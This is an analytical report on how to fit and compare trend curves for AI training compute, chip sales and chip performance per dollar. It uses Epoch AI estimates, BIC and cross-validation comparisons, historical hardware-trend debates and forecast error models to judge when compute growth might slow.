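Using the wrong row can cause large errors. Forecasting chip sales four years ahead with the 5× annual growth rate of training compute would overestimate them 16-fold if sales kept to their own 2.5× trend.

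The stock of chips and yearly chip sales are easy to confuse, but their growth rates can differ for years. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If it started that year at 1 unit, sales added 2 units. If yearly sales then grow 2.5×, the next two years add 5 and 12.5 units, and the stock reaches 8 and then 20.5. Its growth slows from 3× to 2.7× and then 2.6×, only gradually approaching the growth rate of sales. A cut in chip sales would also take time to show up in the stock.

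Some of the chips sold are also not yet in use, because installation takes time. Epoch AI puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, and if it takes two, about 12 million. A single developer's share is even less certain. Epoch AI gives a range of 1 million to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind because it doesn't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and other products. A plan to limit what one laboratory can do depends more on that laboratory's share than on the world total.

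To assess export controls, analysts need to compare China with the rest of the world, which world totals don't allow. Epoch AI has fitted separate trends for Chinese and non-Chinese language models, each based on a running top ten. It counts a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers is headquartered in China. The Chinese trend covers models trained on chips in any country, so it can't by itself show how many advanced chips are in China.

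None of these series measures how much useful work a chip does when it runs a finished model. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6×. An official who used the chip figures alone would underestimate growth in the number of AI agents that could work at once.

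## Fitting and comparing curves for training compute

Analysts usually estimate the growth rate of training compute for a chosen set of models with log-linear regression. They plot the base-10 logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date, then find the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The slope is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, and ten raised to the slope is the yearly growth factor.

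Epoch AI's training compute estimates for five well-known language models illustrate the steps. They are 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 (May 2020), 8.6 × 10^23 for Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG (October 2021), 2.5 × 10^24 for Google's PaLM (April 2022), 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra (December 2023). The base-10 logarithms are 23.49, 23.93, 24.40, 25.30 and 25.70. The best-fitting line through them rises 0.666 a year, so compute grows by a factor of 10^0.666, or about 4.6×, a year. GPT-3 used about 1.6 times the line's value for its date, and Megatron-Turing used about half the line's value. In a sample this small, a single model can change the estimate a lot. Without GPT-3, it is 6.8× a year.

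The bootstrap measures that sensitivity. A program randomly draws a new sample of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. It refits the line, repeats this about a thousand times, and reports the range that holds the middle 90% or 95% of the results. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) also multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2 in each round, to allow for errors in the estimates. For the seven models that set compute records between 2016 and 2022, the interval for the doubling time was 2.3 to 19.3 months, or growth of 1.5× to 37× a year. The bootstrap can't detect an error that all the estimates share, such as a wrong assumption about how busy the chips were.

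A projected date can be very uncertain even when the growth rate has a narrow interval. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier language model training runs has grown 1.4× a year since 2020, with an interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense. Its central estimates imply that runs will reach that limit in May 2027, but the interval is August 2025 to September 2029 because both the limit and the trend are uncertain.

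### Scoring rival curves

Regression estimates the parameters of a curve that the analyst has already chosen. Choosing between curves is harder, because extra parameters improve the fit even when they capture only noise. A kinked exponential, for instance, always fits the same data at least as well as a plain one, since it can use the same growth rate on both sides of the break.

The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) corrects for this by adding a penalty for each parameter. Leaving out a constant, and assuming that the errors on the logarithmic scale follow a bell curve, it is:

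BIC = n × ln(S ÷ n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of models, S is the total squared error and k is the number of parameters. A lower score is better. With 333 models, each extra parameter adds ln 333, or 5.8, to the score, so it improves the score only if it cuts the squared error by more than about 1.7%.

If two curves were equally plausible beforehand, a BIC difference of *d* gives rough odds of e^(d ÷ 2) to 1 in favour of the curve with the lower score. A difference of 2 is about 3 to 1 and a difference of 10 about 150 to 1. As a rule of thumb, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology treats a difference below 2 as insignificant, 2 to 5 as weak evidence and 5 to 10 as strong (*Scaling AI*, 2023). These odds only compare the candidate curves with each other, so the best of them may still be a poor one.

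Cross-validation tests prediction more directly. In ten-fold cross-validation, the analyst splits the AI models into ten groups, fits the curve to nine, measures the squared error on the tenth, and repeats this for each group. A curve that fits noise will tend to predict the omitted models poorly. But the groups are usually random, so most omitted models have earlier and later neighbours in the data. A curve can therefore pass this test and still fail when extended five years past the last data point, as a policy forecast requires.

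### No clear winner for notable models

In 2024, Epoch AI fitted four curves to its 333 compute estimates for notable models released from 2010 to May 2024. The prediction error in the table comes from ten-fold cross-validation and is in squared orders of magnitude (OOM).

| Curve | BIC | Prediction error | Resamples in which it scored better than the plain exponential | Latest growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
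| Plain exponential | 1351.9 | 3.27 | n/a | 4.1× |
| Kinked | 1358.1 | 3.27 | 42% | 5.6× |
| Kinked with a jump | 1361.3 | 3.28 | 46% | 4.6× |
| Hyperbolic | 1354.5 | 3.24 | 24% | n/a |

The plain exponential has the best BIC, but it beats the hyperbolic curve by only 2.7 points, which corresponds to odds of about 4 to 1 in its favor. The hyperbolic curve has a slightly smaller prediction error. Epoch AI concluded that no alternative was robustly better than the plain exponential and that it couldn't rule out an acceleration.

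The result is indecisive because the data are so scattered. A prediction error of 3.27 means that the typical model is 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 60, from the line. With that much noise, the date of the break is poorly constrained, with an interval from November 2013 to October 2023. The interval for growth after the break runs from 3.9× to more than 100,000× a year. The implausible upper end comes from resamples in which the best break falls close to the end of the data, so the second line is fitted to a few models released within months of each other.

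The score also depends on how one counts parameters. A continuous kink adds two parameters to the plain exponential, a break date and a second rate, but Epoch AI's published scores and significance tests match a penalty for three. With a penalty for two, the kinked curve would score 1352.3, almost the same as the plain exponential. The 42% and 46% may err the other way, in favour of curves with a break, because a resample contains duplicate models and a curve with a free break can bend towards them. On the real data, the curve with a jump scores 9.5 worse than the exponential, outside the range of −13.1 to 9.0 that the resamples produced.

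A longer window of data makes the case for acceleration look stronger. Sevilla and colleagues found that compute doubled every 21.3 months between 1952 and 2010 and every 5.7 months for most models after that, so annual growth rose from about 1.5× to 4.3×. They treated this as a break between eras. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that the same history might reflect smoothly accelerating growth. An analyst who starts the data in 2010 leaves out the main evidence for smooth acceleration.

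### The 2018 break at the frontier

The ranking of the same four curves is much clearer for the running top ten. Epoch AI ran the comparison with and without the two AlphaGo models, the outliers from 2017. Scores can be compared within a column but not between columns, because the columns use different data.

| Curve | BIC with AlphaGo | Latest growth with AlphaGo | BIC without AlphaGo | Latest growth without AlphaGo |
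|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain exponential | 239.3 | 5.3× | 222.4 | 5.3× |
| Kinked | 201.4 | 3.3× | 201.5 | 4.2× |
| Kinked with a jump | 195.1 | 4.4× | 203.2 | 4.8× |
| Hyperbolic | 276.1 | n/a | 261.6 | n/a |

Both curves with a break scored better than the plain exponential in every bootstrap resample. The hyperbolic curve scored worse than the exponential in all of them, and on the real data it trailed the exponential by 37 points with the AlphaGo models included and 39 without them. A hyperbolic curve can only represent accelerating growth, but growth at the frontier had slowed.

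Epoch AI's tables label the kinked curve "discrete acceleration", which is misleading here. The curve allows one change of rate in either direction, and for the frontier models the rate falls, to 3.3× a year with the AlphaGo models and 4.2× without. The best break date is January 2018 in both cases, with an interval of October 2016 to August 2019 when the AlphaGo models are excluded. For every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20, a curve with a jump scored 38 to 53 points better than the plain exponential, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of ten models.

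The break is probably real, but it is small compared with the scatter around it and barely improves prediction. Without the AlphaGo models, the kinked curve leads the plain exponential by 21 BIC points, which implies odds of more than 30,000 to 1 in its favor. Those odds are too high, because BIC assumes independent errors and the frontier models come from a few companies whose compute Epoch AI estimates in similar ways. The kinked curve's prediction error is 0.51, against 0.53 for the exponential, so the typical miss shrinks only from a factor of 5.3 to a factor of 5.2.

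The choice of curve still matters for forecasts because growth compounds. Over five years, growth of 5.3× a year gives more than three times as much compute as growth of 4.2×. The choice also changes the estimated time for frontier compute to rise from the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the Californian one of 10^26 by up to about six months. That tenfold rise takes 17 months on the plain exponential, 18 on the curve with a jump, 19 on the kinked curve, and 23 on the kinked curve that includes the AlphaGo models.

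That slowest estimate now looks doubtful. Sevilla and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. In Epoch AI's more recent list of notable models, AlphaGo Zero took 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, nearly 500 times less than GPT-3. If the new figure is right, AlphaGo Zero did not set a compute record, since Google's translation system GNMT had used 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP a year earlier. The two Go models would then be ordinary members of the top ten, and the fits that leave them out would describe the trend better.

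Lohn had already found a kink in December 2023, using models with at least 10% of the previous record holder's compute. The kinked line's BIC was 32 points better than the straight line's. Lohn also used the Akaike Information Criterion, which penalizes each parameter by 2 instead of BIC's ln n, and estimated from it a one in fifty million chance that the straight line was better. Lohn took the kink as an early sign that diminishing returns were weakening the drive to build larger models. But the fit only describes a single drop to a lower constant growth rate, so it isn't evidence of a further decline.

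Epoch AI suggests a different cause, without much confidence. Before 2018, experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so developers could scale up quickly on existing clusters. Runs much above 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take longer to acquire, so the fast growth of the 2010s would be the anomaly.

The choice of curve makes a far bigger difference for language models. A plain exponential fitted to the running top ten language models grows 10× a year. An exponential with a break in mid-2020, which scored better in 98% of resamples, grows 5.0× a year after the break. Over five more years, the first rate would multiply compute by 100,000 and the second by about 3,000. Language models are the clearest case in the data for using a break, and there is a good reason for one in mid-2020, because they had by then caught up with the largest models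 of other kinds.

BIC and cross-validation can favour different curves, as they did when Epoch AI tested whether Gemini Ultra marked an acceleration in compute growth for Google's largest models. A curve with a jump scored 34 points better on BIC than the plain exponential, but its cross-validated prediction error was higher, at 1.50 against 1.37. The growth rate after the break was 3.5× or 5.2× a year, depending on whether the curve was allowed to jump, so the fits don't show whether growth sped up or slowed down. Epoch AI kept the plain exponential, which seems right.

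### Why a ceiling would not show up in time

None of Epoch AI's four candidates was a logistic curve, and adding one would not have helped. Dividing the logistic formula by the exponential that it resembles early on leaves a simple ratio:

logistic ÷ exponential = 1 − C ÷ K

A logistic curve falls short of the exponential by C/K, the share of the ceiling K that current compute C has reached. When compute is at a tenth of the ceiling, the shortfall is 10%, or about 0.05 orders of magnitude (OOM). The frontier models scatter around their trend by about 0.7 OOM, roughly fifteen times as much.

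When training compute is at a tenth of the logistic's ceiling, BIC would prefer the exponential even if the logistic were true. Epoch AI's scores imply about 90 models in the frontier sample, so the penalty for the logistic's extra parameter is about 4.5, while ten models at that level would improve the fit by only about 0.04. Even an analyst who knew the exponential exactly would need more than 900 such models to detect the shortfall from it with reasonable confidence.

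When compute is halfway to the ceiling, it is 50% below the exponential trend, and detecting that gap would take a little over 20 models. But if growth starts at 5× a year, compute rises from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it in 16 months, and the frontier sample has grown by only about six models a year. Growth would therefore have almost stopped by the time the data showed the ceiling.

By the same arithmetic, if growth fell from 5× to 2.5× a year, compute would drop a further 0.3 OOM below the old trend each year. With six models a year and the same scatter, the kinked curve would take about three years to score better than the plain exponential on BIC. The kinked reference curve breaks in July 2027, so a statistical test on training compute alone would not confirm the break until around the middle of 2030. An official who relied on the old trend until then would be overestimating the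 largest run about eightfold. Evidence of a coming slowdown has to come from what drives compute, such as budgets, chips and power.

### How past extrapolations fared

Extending an old growth rate and comparing it with later models is a harder test than measuring its fit to past data. Several published rates can be tested this way. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months, using 15 systems released since 2012. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Lyzhov (2021) added seven later models and concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found two trends, with compute doubling every 9.9 months for unusually large models and every 5.7 months for the rest. In 2024, Epoch AI recommended a growth rate of 4× to 5× a year.

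The table projects training compute at each growth rate from GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP, May 2020) to the release dates of three later models.

| Source of the rate | Growth a year | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez, 2018 | 11.5× | 2.8 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 8.3 × 10^28 |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | 1.4× at most | 7.9 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
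| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022, largest models | 2.3× | 3.1 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022, other models | 4.3× | 1.8 × 10^25 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI, 2024, lower rate | 4× | 1.4 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI, 2024, upper rate | 5× | 2.7 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| Epoch AI's estimate for the model | n/a | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |

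The 2018 rate overestimates GPT-4's training compute by a factor of about 14 and Grok 4's by a factor of about 165. The 2021 rate underestimates GPT-4's by a factor of about 25. Sevilla and colleagues refitted the years behind the 2018 rate with 31 models and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to Amodei and Hernandez's original figure, so the 2018 rate was not a miscalculation. Compute grew unusually fast from 2012 to 2018, and a straight line fitted to those years cannot show that the fast period is about to end.

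Epoch AI's 4× and 5× trend lines came within a factor of two of the training compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI derived the two rates from a sample that included both models, which weakens this evidence. Grok 4 is a fair test because it came out after the sample closed. The 4× line is about a quarter below the estimate of Grok 4's training compute, and the 5× line is a little more than twice the estimate. Both differences are well within the estimate's uncertainty.

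The 2022 rate for the other models gives the most accurate line, within about 12% in all three cases, but it came from a series that deliberately left out the largest models. The trend from Sevilla and colleagues' separate series for the largest models was more than six times too low, although it would have seemed the natural choice for forecasting GPT-4. That series had only 16 models, which they chose by eye before setting a statistical cutoff, and they warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise. Nobody in 2022 had a strong reason to extend the smaller models' rate from GPT-3, so some of that rate's accuracy is luck.

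Forecasts that the trend would break have a mixed record too. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, extended the 3.4-month doubling to estimate when it would become impossible. At constant chip prices, the largest model would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027, because falling prices make little difference when compute grows 11.5× a year. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at most.

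They were right about that trend, but by their own figures compute had already fallen below it. Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days (one petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP), compared with 20,000 on the 2018 trend line. By the end of 2021 the line reached just over a million petaFLOPS-days, or about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, while the largest 2021 model on Epoch AI's list, Google's FLAN 137B, took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

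Lohn and Musser's policy advice was less well founded. They expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly, and still recommended that governments focus on attracting and training researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power. The compute used in the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Showing that growth of 11.5× a year can't last doesn't rule out growth of 4× or 5×, so the case for downplaying compute also requires an argument against those rates.

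A trend fitted to only a few models can predict badly, as OpenAI's GPT series shows. Lohn pointed out in 2023 that the gaps between successive versions had been about 250, 500 and 1,000 days. Another doubling would have put GPT-5's release in the autumn of 2028, but OpenAI released it in 2025. Extrapolating model size worked no better. Transformer reports that each earlier version had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and the trend implied that GPT-5 would need about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining. Instead, it probably used less compute than the previous version, GPT-4.5.

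### Fits that include 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's latest update, from November 2026, still gives a headline growth rate of 5× a year for training compute. At that rate, the 10,000-fold rise since 2020 would take 5.7 years, so the fitted line probably ends in late 2025 or early 2026 and uses little or no data from this year's models.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a lower rate, 3.5× a year, from a log-linear regression through twelve representative frontier models. They range from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained with about 10^17 FLOP, to estimated 2026 training runs of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Those two endpoints alone imply 4.8× a year, so the models in between must lower the slope considerably. With twelve hand-picked models, the choice of models probably matters more than the fitting method. The paper extends its rate to 2035, which multiplies compute by about 80,000,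 compared with about 400,000 in its next scenario, at 4.2× a year.

The lines that matched Grok 4 in July 2025 have fit much worse since. By December 2026 the 4× line from GPT-3 reaches 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP and the 5× line reaches 1.1 × 10^28, respectively 5 and 22 times the largest run that Epoch AI lists. Even if the Grok 4 estimate were off by a factor of 3, both gaps would remain. Either a developer has trained something much larger without disclosing it, or growth in the compute of single runs has slowed for now. Statements from Anthropic and OpenAI this year suggest a slowdown.

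Epoch AI's 2024 method would be slow to detect a slowdown. To avoid fitting noise, it excluded any break in the trend that left fewer than ten models on one side. If growth slowed after Grok 4, the method could not test for that break until developers had released ten more frontier models and Epoch AI had found enough information to estimate the compute of each.

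## Fitting curves to chip performance and price

Records of frontier training compute cover about fifteen years, too short a period to tell most curves apart. Records of computing hardware go back more than a century, and people have argued for decades about which curve fits them. The answer affects forecasts of training compute, which depend partly on chip performance per dollar.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

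In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that the rate of exponential growth in computing is itself growing exponentially. In *What's Your Law?* (2004), an online essay collection from Edge, he wrote that computing per dollar took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years around 1950 and about one year by 2004. He attributed this acceleration to a feedback loop in which people put more resources into improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective.

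The *Singularity Is Near Appendix* to Kurzweil's 2005 book compares several versions of this loop, using W for the world's stock of knowledge. W grows exponentially if its rate of increase is proportional to W, and hyperbolically if that rate is proportional to W² or any other power above 1. Kurzweil found the infinite knowledge implied by hyperbolic growth hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, so he instead added a growth term proportional to W × log W, which produces a double exponential. He also thought the double exponential matched the trends to date.

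Even on Kurzweil's figures, the acceleration is slow. The growth rate tripled in about 104 years, so it rose by about 1% a year, whereas the accelerating reference curve for training compute assumes 10%. If a curve started at 5× a year and accelerated at Kurzweil's pace, it would be about a quarter above the steady curve after five years. The accelerating reference curve would be eleven times the steady curve by then.

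Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) questioned the data behind claims like Kurzweil's. Gordon Moore's original observation concerned the number of components on a chip and the cheapest way to make them. Tuomi argued that later writers had stretched it to cover processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development, often far beyond Moore's assumptions. According to a summary by the economist Arnold Kling, Tuomi found doubling times closer to three years than to the popular eighteen months. Over 20 years, doubling every eighteen months gives about a 10,000-fold improvement, compared with about 100-fold for doubling every three years.

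Kurzweil replied by comparing two computers. One, which Kurzweil had used at MIT in 1967, cost several million dollars and ran at 250,000 instructions per second. The other, bought recently, cost $2,000 and ran at a billion. Kurzweil wrote that if Tuomi was right, neither machine had ever existed, and accused Tuomi of trying to prove that progress was linear. Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, point out that Tuomi never said it was. They think Tuomi used the word "exponential" strictly and Kurzweil used it very loosely.

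If the first of the two computers cost $3 million and Kurzweil bought the second around 2003, instructions per second per dollar rose about six-million-fold in 36 years, doubling every 19 months on average. These two points aren't enough to tell which curve the growth followed, because a plain exponential, a double exponential and a series of spurts could all pass through them.

### Six long records

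A better test needs many points over a long period. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) uses six series that Koh and Magee compiled in 2006. The series cover the storage, transmission and processing of information, each measured as raw performance and as performance per dollar. Five of the six begin in the nineteenth century. The processing data run from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, and the storage data start with punch cards. Nagy and colleagues kept only the points that set a record.

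Koh and Magee had fitted plain exponentials. Nagy and colleagues mainly used a hyperbolic formula, in which the growth rate is proportional to performance raised to a power *b*, and they allowed for the tendency of neighbouring records to miss the trend in the same direction. Growth speeds up if *b* is positive, follows a plain exponential if *b* is zero, and slows down if *b* is negative. The estimate of *b* was positive in all six series, and none of the approximate 95% intervals included zero, so they rejected the plain exponential in every case.

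They then compared the hyperbolic curve with two other curves that can represent acceleration.

| Curve | Parameters | Result across the six series |
|---|---|---|
| Plain exponential | 4 | Rejected in all six |
| Hyperbolic | 5 | Close to the kinked curve |
| Kinked exponential | 6 | Better BIC than the hyperbolic curve in five |
| Double exponential | 5 | Worse BIC than the hyperbolic curve in four |

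The three accelerating curves had BIC values too close to rank them clearly. So Kurzweil was right that growth in computing had sped up over the long run, but the data did not single out the double exponential, which narrowly came third. The hyperbolic fits also give a date when each series would reach infinity, but the errors on those dates were too large for the dates to be meaningful.

Nagy and colleagues expected the kinked curve to forecast poorly even though it scored best, because an analyst who allows two trends has no good reason to rule out a third. They also warned that all their fits describe past data and may not predict anything.

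A century of acceleration has limited relevance to most policy questions, because forecasts for compute thresholds or safety plans rarely extend more than ten years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took the long-run studies to mean that a plain exponential may be a reasonable approximation over 50 years or less.

### Series that slowed, and chains of S-curves

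Some hardware series have slowed well within 50 years, and Muehlhauser and Rieber collected several examples in 2014. Processor clock speed stopped growing exponentially in 2004. The trend line in Kurzweil's 2005 book, which relied on an industry forecast from 2002, turned out to be far too high. The capacity of DRAM, the standard computer memory, had grown fourfold every three years for about two decades, or 1.6× a year. From 1998 it doubled every two years, or 1.4× a year, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once, or 1.2× a year. The price of hard-drive storage fell exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed fairly flat.

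Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially when Muehlhauser and Rieber wrote. Manufacturers had responded to the limit on clock speed by putting several processor cores on each chip. A broad measure of performance can therefore keep growing after one source of growth runs out, if engineers find another.

A common explanation for long exponentials is that they consist of successive S-curves. In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), the investor Steve Jurvetson describes each technology as following an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. A general capability such as computation stays close to an exponential because a new technology takes over as the old one levels off. *The real cost of sequencing* (2016) gives the same explanation for Moore's law and for Kryder's law, the equivalent for hard drives.

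Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, compared trend curves for chips made by Fairchild and Intel between 1959 and 2013. They measured transistors per square millimetre because transistor counts also rise when chips get bigger. A kinked exponential, doubling every 17 months at first and every 33 months later, scored −26 on a version of the Akaike criterion for small samples, where lower is better. Two S-curves scored −40 and six scored −46. In the six-curve fit, density repeatedly rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. Burg and Ausubel link these waves to inventions such as silicon-gate transistors and deep-ultraviolet lithography.

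Their result supports the idea that progress came in waves, but the number of waves is less certain. Six S-curves need 18 parameters, and the data contain at most 55 chips, one per year. Fitting past waves is also much easier than predicting the next one, since a chain of S-curves doesn't show when, or whether, another will come.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

All the curves so far treat progress as a function of time. Kling reports that Tuomi also objected to this, and didn't think improvements in computing should be treated as "manna from a technological heaven". In 1936 Theodore Wright related progress to production instead, observing from data on aeroplanes that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In this debate, "Moore's law" means the more general claim that cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

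Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared the two laws in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, from beer to computer memory. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past year, forecast later costs, and repeated this for every possible year. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, by a small margin. Accuracy varied about ten times more between technologies than between formulas. The researchers also tried a formula that combined the two laws, which fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

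The economist Devendra Sahal worked out why Moore's law and Wright's law agree. If cumulative production grows by the same factor every year, each doubling takes the same time, so a constant percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a constant percentage fall per year. Nagy and colleagues found that production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) added that Wright's law could forecast noticeably better only if production growth fluctuated a great deal, which it seldom does.

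Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when a policy changes production, for example by limiting how many chips a company may make or sell. Suppose cumulative output of AI chips, measured in computing power, triples every year and performance per dollar rises 49% a year. Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative output would then cut the cost of computing by 22%. If a policy slowed the growth of cumulative output to 1.5× a year, Wright's law would predict that performance per dollar grows only 16% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 49%. After five years, performance per dollar would have grown 2.1-fold under Wright's law and 7.3-fold under Moore's.

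Past data on AI chips can't easily show which prediction is right, because output and performance per dollar have risen together. Lafond and colleagues point out that progress may have caused the growth in output instead, since cheaper products sell in larger numbers. They also cite studies in which technologies improved a lot with little growth in production. If those cases are typical, limiting output would slow progress less than Wright's law predicts. Forecasters who expect no change in policy can use either law, but anyone estimating the effect of a production limit has to judge how much production contributes to progress.

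### How large the errors get

Farmer and Lafond estimated how wrong a simple exponential forecast is likely to be. They treated the cost of each technology as a random walk with drift, meaning that its logarithm falls by an average amount each year plus a random shock. Because the shocks add up, the forecast should start from the latest cost, not from a trend line fitted through the whole history. In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error of a forecast is:

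squared error = K² × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

Here K is the typical size of the yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from errors in the estimated trend. The second term is larger when the forecast covers more years than the record does.

They tested the model on 53 technologies, using thousands of forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with time about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After correcting for that, the model matched the data well. Farmer and Lafond's corrected formula, with their estimates for three kinds of hardware, gives these typical errors:

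| Technology | Improvement in cost per year | Typical error after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 1.6× | 1.3× | 2.1× | 3.2× |
| Hard drives | 1.8× | 1.4× | 2.9× | 5.3× |
| DRAM | 1.6× | 1.5× | 3.3× | 6.2× |

About a third of forecasts would be too high or too low by more than the factor shown. For transistors, the ten-year forecast is about a 150-fold improvement, so the range would be roughly 47-fold to 470-fold.

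Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. Forecasts improved with more years of data, up to the 16-year limit of their test. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though they had much less data for those horizons.

### AI chips improve in steps

The record of actual spending on AI chips is much shorter. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* covers the 12 quarters from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total computing power of the AI chips sold by the money spent on them, in 2025 dollars. It multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in its number format, so a chip's measured performance doesn't rise just because it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. An exponential fitted to all 12 quarters gives a growth rate of 49% a year, with a 90% interval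 of 36% to 66%.

That single rate describes the period poorly, because growth was only about 6% a year before buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips and roughly 100% a year while they did. Blackwell's share of spending rose from a fifth in the last quarter of 2024 to about four-fifths a year later. This step shows signs of ending too. Performance per dollar rose only 2.5% in the last quarter of 2025, after rising 16% to 25% in each of the previous four quarters.

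The table shows the growth rate that the same method gives for each two-year window in Epoch AI's data, and the gain after five years if that rate continued.

| Window | Growth a year | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q4 2024 | 19% | 2.4× |
| Q2 2023 to Q1 2025 | 38% | 5.0× |
| Q3 2023 to Q2 2025 | 58% | 9.9× |
| Q4 2023 to Q3 2025 | 76% | 17× |
| Q1 2024 to Q4 2025 | 83% | 20× |
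| All 12 quarters | 49% | 7.3× |

Moving the start of the window by one year raises the growth rate from 19% to 83%. Only two of the five windows give a growth rate within Epoch AI's own interval. On the steady curve, the largest training run in July 2030 would cost about $640 billion at the lowest of the five growth rates and $75 billion at the highest.

The average also depends on which chips people buy. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the average purchase, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed to comply with American export limits, offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Without the H20, the average for the first quarter of 2025 would be 9% higher.

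Comparing chips at the same stage of their product cycle avoids most of the problem with time windows. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch in 2016 but is about 200 times as fast. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, an improvement of 49% a year over nine years. This rate is close to the 12-quarter fit partly by luck, since it comes from only two chips, but it suggests that 19% and 83% are both poor estimates of the long-run rate.

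A longer study of Nvidia's data-centre chips gives a similar rate. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that 16-bit performance grew 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years, while launch prices doubled about every five years. These rates imply that performance per dollar grew very roughly 40% a year. Some earlier studies found 16-bit growth 26 to 37 percentage points lower. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the difference largely to those studies including many rarely used chips and separating AI-specific operations from the rest. They also found that memory capacity and bandwidth grew only about 23% a year, so a run that has to wait for data from memory gains less from a new chip than the chip's peak speed suggests.

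Farmer and Lafond's method gives a rough estimate of the error in a five-year forecast from these records. In their data, a technology that improved 49% a year would typically have yearly shocks of about 0.32 on a natural-log scale. The typical error after five years would be a factor of 4.3 with three years of data and 3.2 with nine. Even with nine years of data, the July 2030 run on the steady curve could cost from about $65 billion to $670 billion.

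## Judging when compute growth will slow or speed up

If growth in training compute halved next summer, statistical tests would need about three years to confirm it. Analysts who want an earlier answer look at the sources of the growth and ask when each will run out. Epoch AI has split the growth for frontier models since 2018 into three sources and fitted a separate exponential to each.

| Source of growth | Growth a year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of total growth |
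|---|---|---|---|
| More chips in each run | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6× a year. This is a little below the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly, because Epoch AI doesn't have all three figures for every model. The headline 5× covers only language models since 2020. Training runs for these models have lengthened by 1.4× a year, so more and faster chips account for the remaining 3.6× or so.

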